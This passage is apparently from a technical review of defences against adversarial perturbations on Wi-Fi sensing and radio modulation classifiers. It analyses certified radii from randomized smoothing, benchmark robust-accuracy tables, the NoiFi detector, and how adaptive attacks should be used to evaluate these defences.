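where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the input is 1.28σ from that boundary, and the correct label keeps its majority until the attacker moves the input that far. For a linear classifier with two labels, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

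The defender can't know p_A exactly, so the software estimates it from a finite number of votes and uses a cautious lower limit. This limits the certified radius even when every vote agrees. With 100,000 unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the software can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.

### Results on Wi-Fi recognition

In the current version of the benchmark, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes test both defences on activity recognition and identification. They train the defended models with a 20 dB budget and attack them at 10 dB, so the attack has ten times the energy of the training perturbations.

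| Defence and measure | NTU-Fi activities | CSI-Bench activities | NTU-Fi identification | CSI-Bench identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, clean accuracy | 95.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training, robust accuracy | 36.3% | 9.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Smoothing, clean accuracy | 93.7% | 77.8% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Smoothing, robust accuracy | 28.6% | 22.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
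| Smoothing, certified accuracy | 82.1% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Smoothing, mean certified radius | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Neither defence protects activity recognition well at this budget. On NTU-Fi, the robust accuracies have standard deviations of about 41 percentage points, so some models probably kept most of their accuracy while others lost nearly all of it. The gap between 36.3% and 28.6% is far too small to rank the two methods.

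Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing gives the strongest security overall. For activities, the evidence for this is the certificates and the results on CSI-Bench, where smoothing kept more accuracy under attack but had lower clean accuracy.

The results also don't show how much adversarial training helped. Undefended CSI-Bench activity models resisted about 41% of white-box attacks at 10 dB, but that figure isn't directly comparable with 9.0% because it includes the weaker attacks with physical constraints. A fair comparison would require running the same attack on the same models with and without the defence.

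### How certified accuracy can exceed robust accuracy

On NTU-Fi activities, smoothing gives a certified accuracy of 82.1% and a robust accuracy of 28.6%. The certified accuracy can be higher because the certificates cover much weaker perturbations than the attack used. At the same budget, certified accuracy could not exceed robust accuracy, since the first is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and the second is an upper bound.

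The radius is a length in the units of the model's input, so the perturbation power it corresponds to depends on how the software scales that input. If the current version of the benchmark normalises its inputs as the earlier one did, each entry has a typical size of 1, and an NTU-Fi recording with 85,500 entries has a typical length of √85,500, or about 292. A radius of 0.59 is then 0.2% of the signal's length, a PSR of about −54 dB. The 10 dB attack allows a perturbation with a length of about 92, which is 157 times the radius and corresponds to about 25,000 times the power.

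The same calculation for CSI-Bench, with 14,000 entries and a radius of 0.49, gives about −48 dB. These figures depend on the scaling of the entries. If typical NTU-Fi entries had a size of 0.1 instead of 1, the radius would correspond to −34 dB, still far below the attack's level.

If the researchers attacked the same smoothed classifier that they certified, the results rule out some ways of scaling the recordings, such as giving each a total length of 1. At that scale, a radius of 0.59 would correspond to −4.6 dB and would cover the 10 dB attack. The attack could then hardly ever have fooled the model on a certified recording, and robust accuracy would have been at least about 82%.

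On NTU-Fi activities, the bounds therefore fit together as follows, if the inputs have unit variance:

| Perturbation power | Bounds on true robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7%, the clean accuracy |
| About −54 dB | At least 82.1%, roughly, from the certificates |
| −10 dB | At most 28.6%, from the attack |

Neither test locates the fall in accuracy within the 44 dB between the last two rows.

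The mean radius of 0.59 probably reflects the test settings more than the models. It is almost identical on three of the four datasets and hardly varies between models, as would happen if it were close to the maximum that unanimous votes can certify. For example, 500 unanimous votes with σ = 0.25 and 99% confidence give a radius of 0.59, though other settings would too. More votes or more noise might have certified larger perturbations.

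However, large radii are hard to certify for long inputs, because the noise spreads its energy over every entry while an attacker can concentrate the perturbation's energy in one direction. With noise as strong as the signal and 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is 3.8σ. Relative to the signal, that is about −38 dB for an NTU-Fi recording with 85,500 entries and −12 dB for a short run of radio samples with 256 entries. To certify the 10 dB budget on NTU-Fi, the classifier would have to label recordings consistently under noise with nearly 600 times the signal's energy.

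### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy

In all four identification results, robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy. This should be impossible for a good non-targeted attack scored on every input, because the attacker can leave unchanged any input that the model already misclassifies.

One likely reason is that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used targeted attacks on identification. If an attack succeeds only when the model outputs a chosen wrong identity, a recording that the model already assigns to some other wrong person counts as a failed attack, and so as robust.

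The scoring may also exclude recordings that the model misclassified before the attack, as it seems to have done in the earlier version. In that case, a robust accuracy of 99.9% and a clean accuracy of 95.8% mean that the model still classifies about 95.7% of all recordings correctly under attack. The activity results would also be slightly lower. For example, adversarial training on NTU-Fi would score about 35% instead of 36.3%.

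The targeted attacks probably also missed errors that a non-targeted attack would have caused. On undefended CSI-Bench identification models, a universal perturbation at 10 dB caused errors 5.5% of the time, while the targeted white-box attack succeeded only about 1% of the time despite having access to each recording. The robust accuracies of 98% and above are therefore loose upper bounds on identification accuracy under a non-targeted attack.

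### Smoothing a modulation classifier

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues apply smoothing to VT-CNN2, the modulation classifier from their attack simulations. They first add noisy copies of the signals to the training data. With ten copies per signal and a σ of 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation power they tested. More noise helped against strong perturbations but made the classifier less accurate against weak ones.

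They attribute part of the improvement to the extra training data, since the network has more parameters than the dataset has signals, so not all of the gain reflects resistance to the attack.

When the classifier is in use, the receiver makes 20 noisy copies of each signal, and the classifier labels each copy. The receiver then tests whether the most common label's lead could be due to chance. In one example, an attack had changed the classifier's label for a QAM64 signal to QAM16. The classifier labeled 14 of the noisy copies QAM64 and six QAM16. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the classifier abstains. It would have needed 15 copies with the same label to answer.

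In a second example, the attack had changed the label from QAM64 to 8PSK, and the classifier labeled all 20 noisy copies correctly. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues describe this result as certified with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to which label wins the vote, so 20 votes for 8PSK, the wrong label, would have passed the same test. With σ = 0.001, 20 unanimous votes at 95% confidence certify a radius of only about 0.0011 around the received signal. The original signal is sure to have the same winning label only if the attacker moved it by less than that.

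The two examples show how the vote works, but not how often it succeeds. Anyone reporting a test-set result would also have to state how they counted abstentions. An eavesdropper whose classifier abstains may be able to wait for another signal, but a fall alarm that abstains during a fall has failed in much the same way as one that gives the wrong label.

### Detecting the perturbation

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise tampered inputs. Shahriar and colleagues built NoiFi, a detector for Wi-Fi sensing that relies on the difference they observed between scrambling a perturbation and scrambling ordinary noise.

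NoiFi works in four steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from clean recordings, reconstructs the input. The difference between the input and the reconstruction is an estimate of the noise.
2. The software shuffles the entries of this estimate to make five scrambled versions.
3. The target classifier processes the estimate and the scrambled versions, and the software records the 512 values in the layer before the output.
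4. If the original estimate is far from the scrambled ones, the software flags the input as an attack.

The whole process takes about 10 milliseconds. Shahriar and colleagues tested it on UT-HAR and on RoboFiSense, which covers robot arm movements. They set the threshold so that fewer than 1% of inputs with harmless noise raised an alarm.

On RoboFiSense, NoiFi detected at least 93% of perturbations from every attack. On UT-HAR, it detected 99% of those from white-box projected gradient descent and 84% when the attacker used a surrogate, but only 45% of those from the single-step sign method. Of 100 perturbations from the white-box sign attack, 72 fooled the classifier and 55 escaped detection, so at least 27 fooled the classifier undetected.

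A false alarm rate of 1% can also be a problem in daily use. A system that classifies a recording every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day, so it could raise up to 432 false alarms.

The perturbations in these tests were strong. On UT-HAR, they had L2 norms of about 130 for inputs with 45,000 entries. If the inputs have unit variance or lie between 0 and 1, the perturbations had at least a third of the signal's energy. A perturbation of −20 dB would leave a fainter trace for the autoencoder to recover.

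Shahriar and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and maximises

L(x + δ, y) − w·D(δ),

where D is the detector's anomaly score and w sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Because the shuffling is random, the attack averages its gradient over several shuffles. As w increased, fewer perturbations fooled the classifier, and the detector still separated attacked inputs from harmless ones almost perfectly.

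This is a serious test, but the attacker minimises the score of the perturbation itself, while NoiFi scores the autoencoder's estimate of it. If the autoencoder treats part of a perturbation as signal, that part never reaches the detector. An attacker could search for such perturbations by also computing gradients through the autoencoder, which this test did not include.

The test also excludes attacks that work without gradients as too slow for live sensing. One of them took 37 seconds per input. Speed matters if the attacker has to respond to each recording, but a universal perturbation can be prepared in advance. A slow attack can also reveal weaknesses that a faster one might later exploit.

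### Attacks adapted to the defence

Defences have often looked strong because researchers tested them with attacks that the defence happened to disable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or misleading. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

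*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that researchers attack the complete defended system with full knowledge of how it works. It also recommends checks that can reveal when the search for an adversarial perturbation has failed, several of which apply directly to sensing.

The first is to adapt the attack to the defence. Against smoothing, the gradient from a single noisy copy is unreliable, so the attacker should average over many copies and increase the loss of the vote. Neither Gopalakrishnan and Hailes nor Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues describe such an attack. A stronger attack could lower the benchmark's robust accuracies for smoothing below 28.6% and 22.5%. The certificates would still hold, because they don't depend on any attack. Shahriar and colleagues do adapt their attack to the shuffling and the score, but not to the autoencoder.

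Adversarial training adds no random step or separate detector, so running APGD directly on the trained model is a reasonable test. But Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also use APGD for training, and the model may learn to resist only that attack. Testing with a margin loss, a gradient-free method and perturbations from other models would reduce the risk of mistaking this for broader robustness.

Stronger attackers should also do better than weaker ones. On some undefended models, however, universal perturbations did better than the benchmark's white-box attacks, so high robust accuracies on the defended models need independent confirmation.

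Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows, because an attacker with unlimited power can replace the input. The defence results cover only the 10 dB budget, so they don't test this. Tests from 40 dB to 0 dB, with equal-power noise at each level, would show whether the attack keeps working as it gains power and where adversarial training stops helping.
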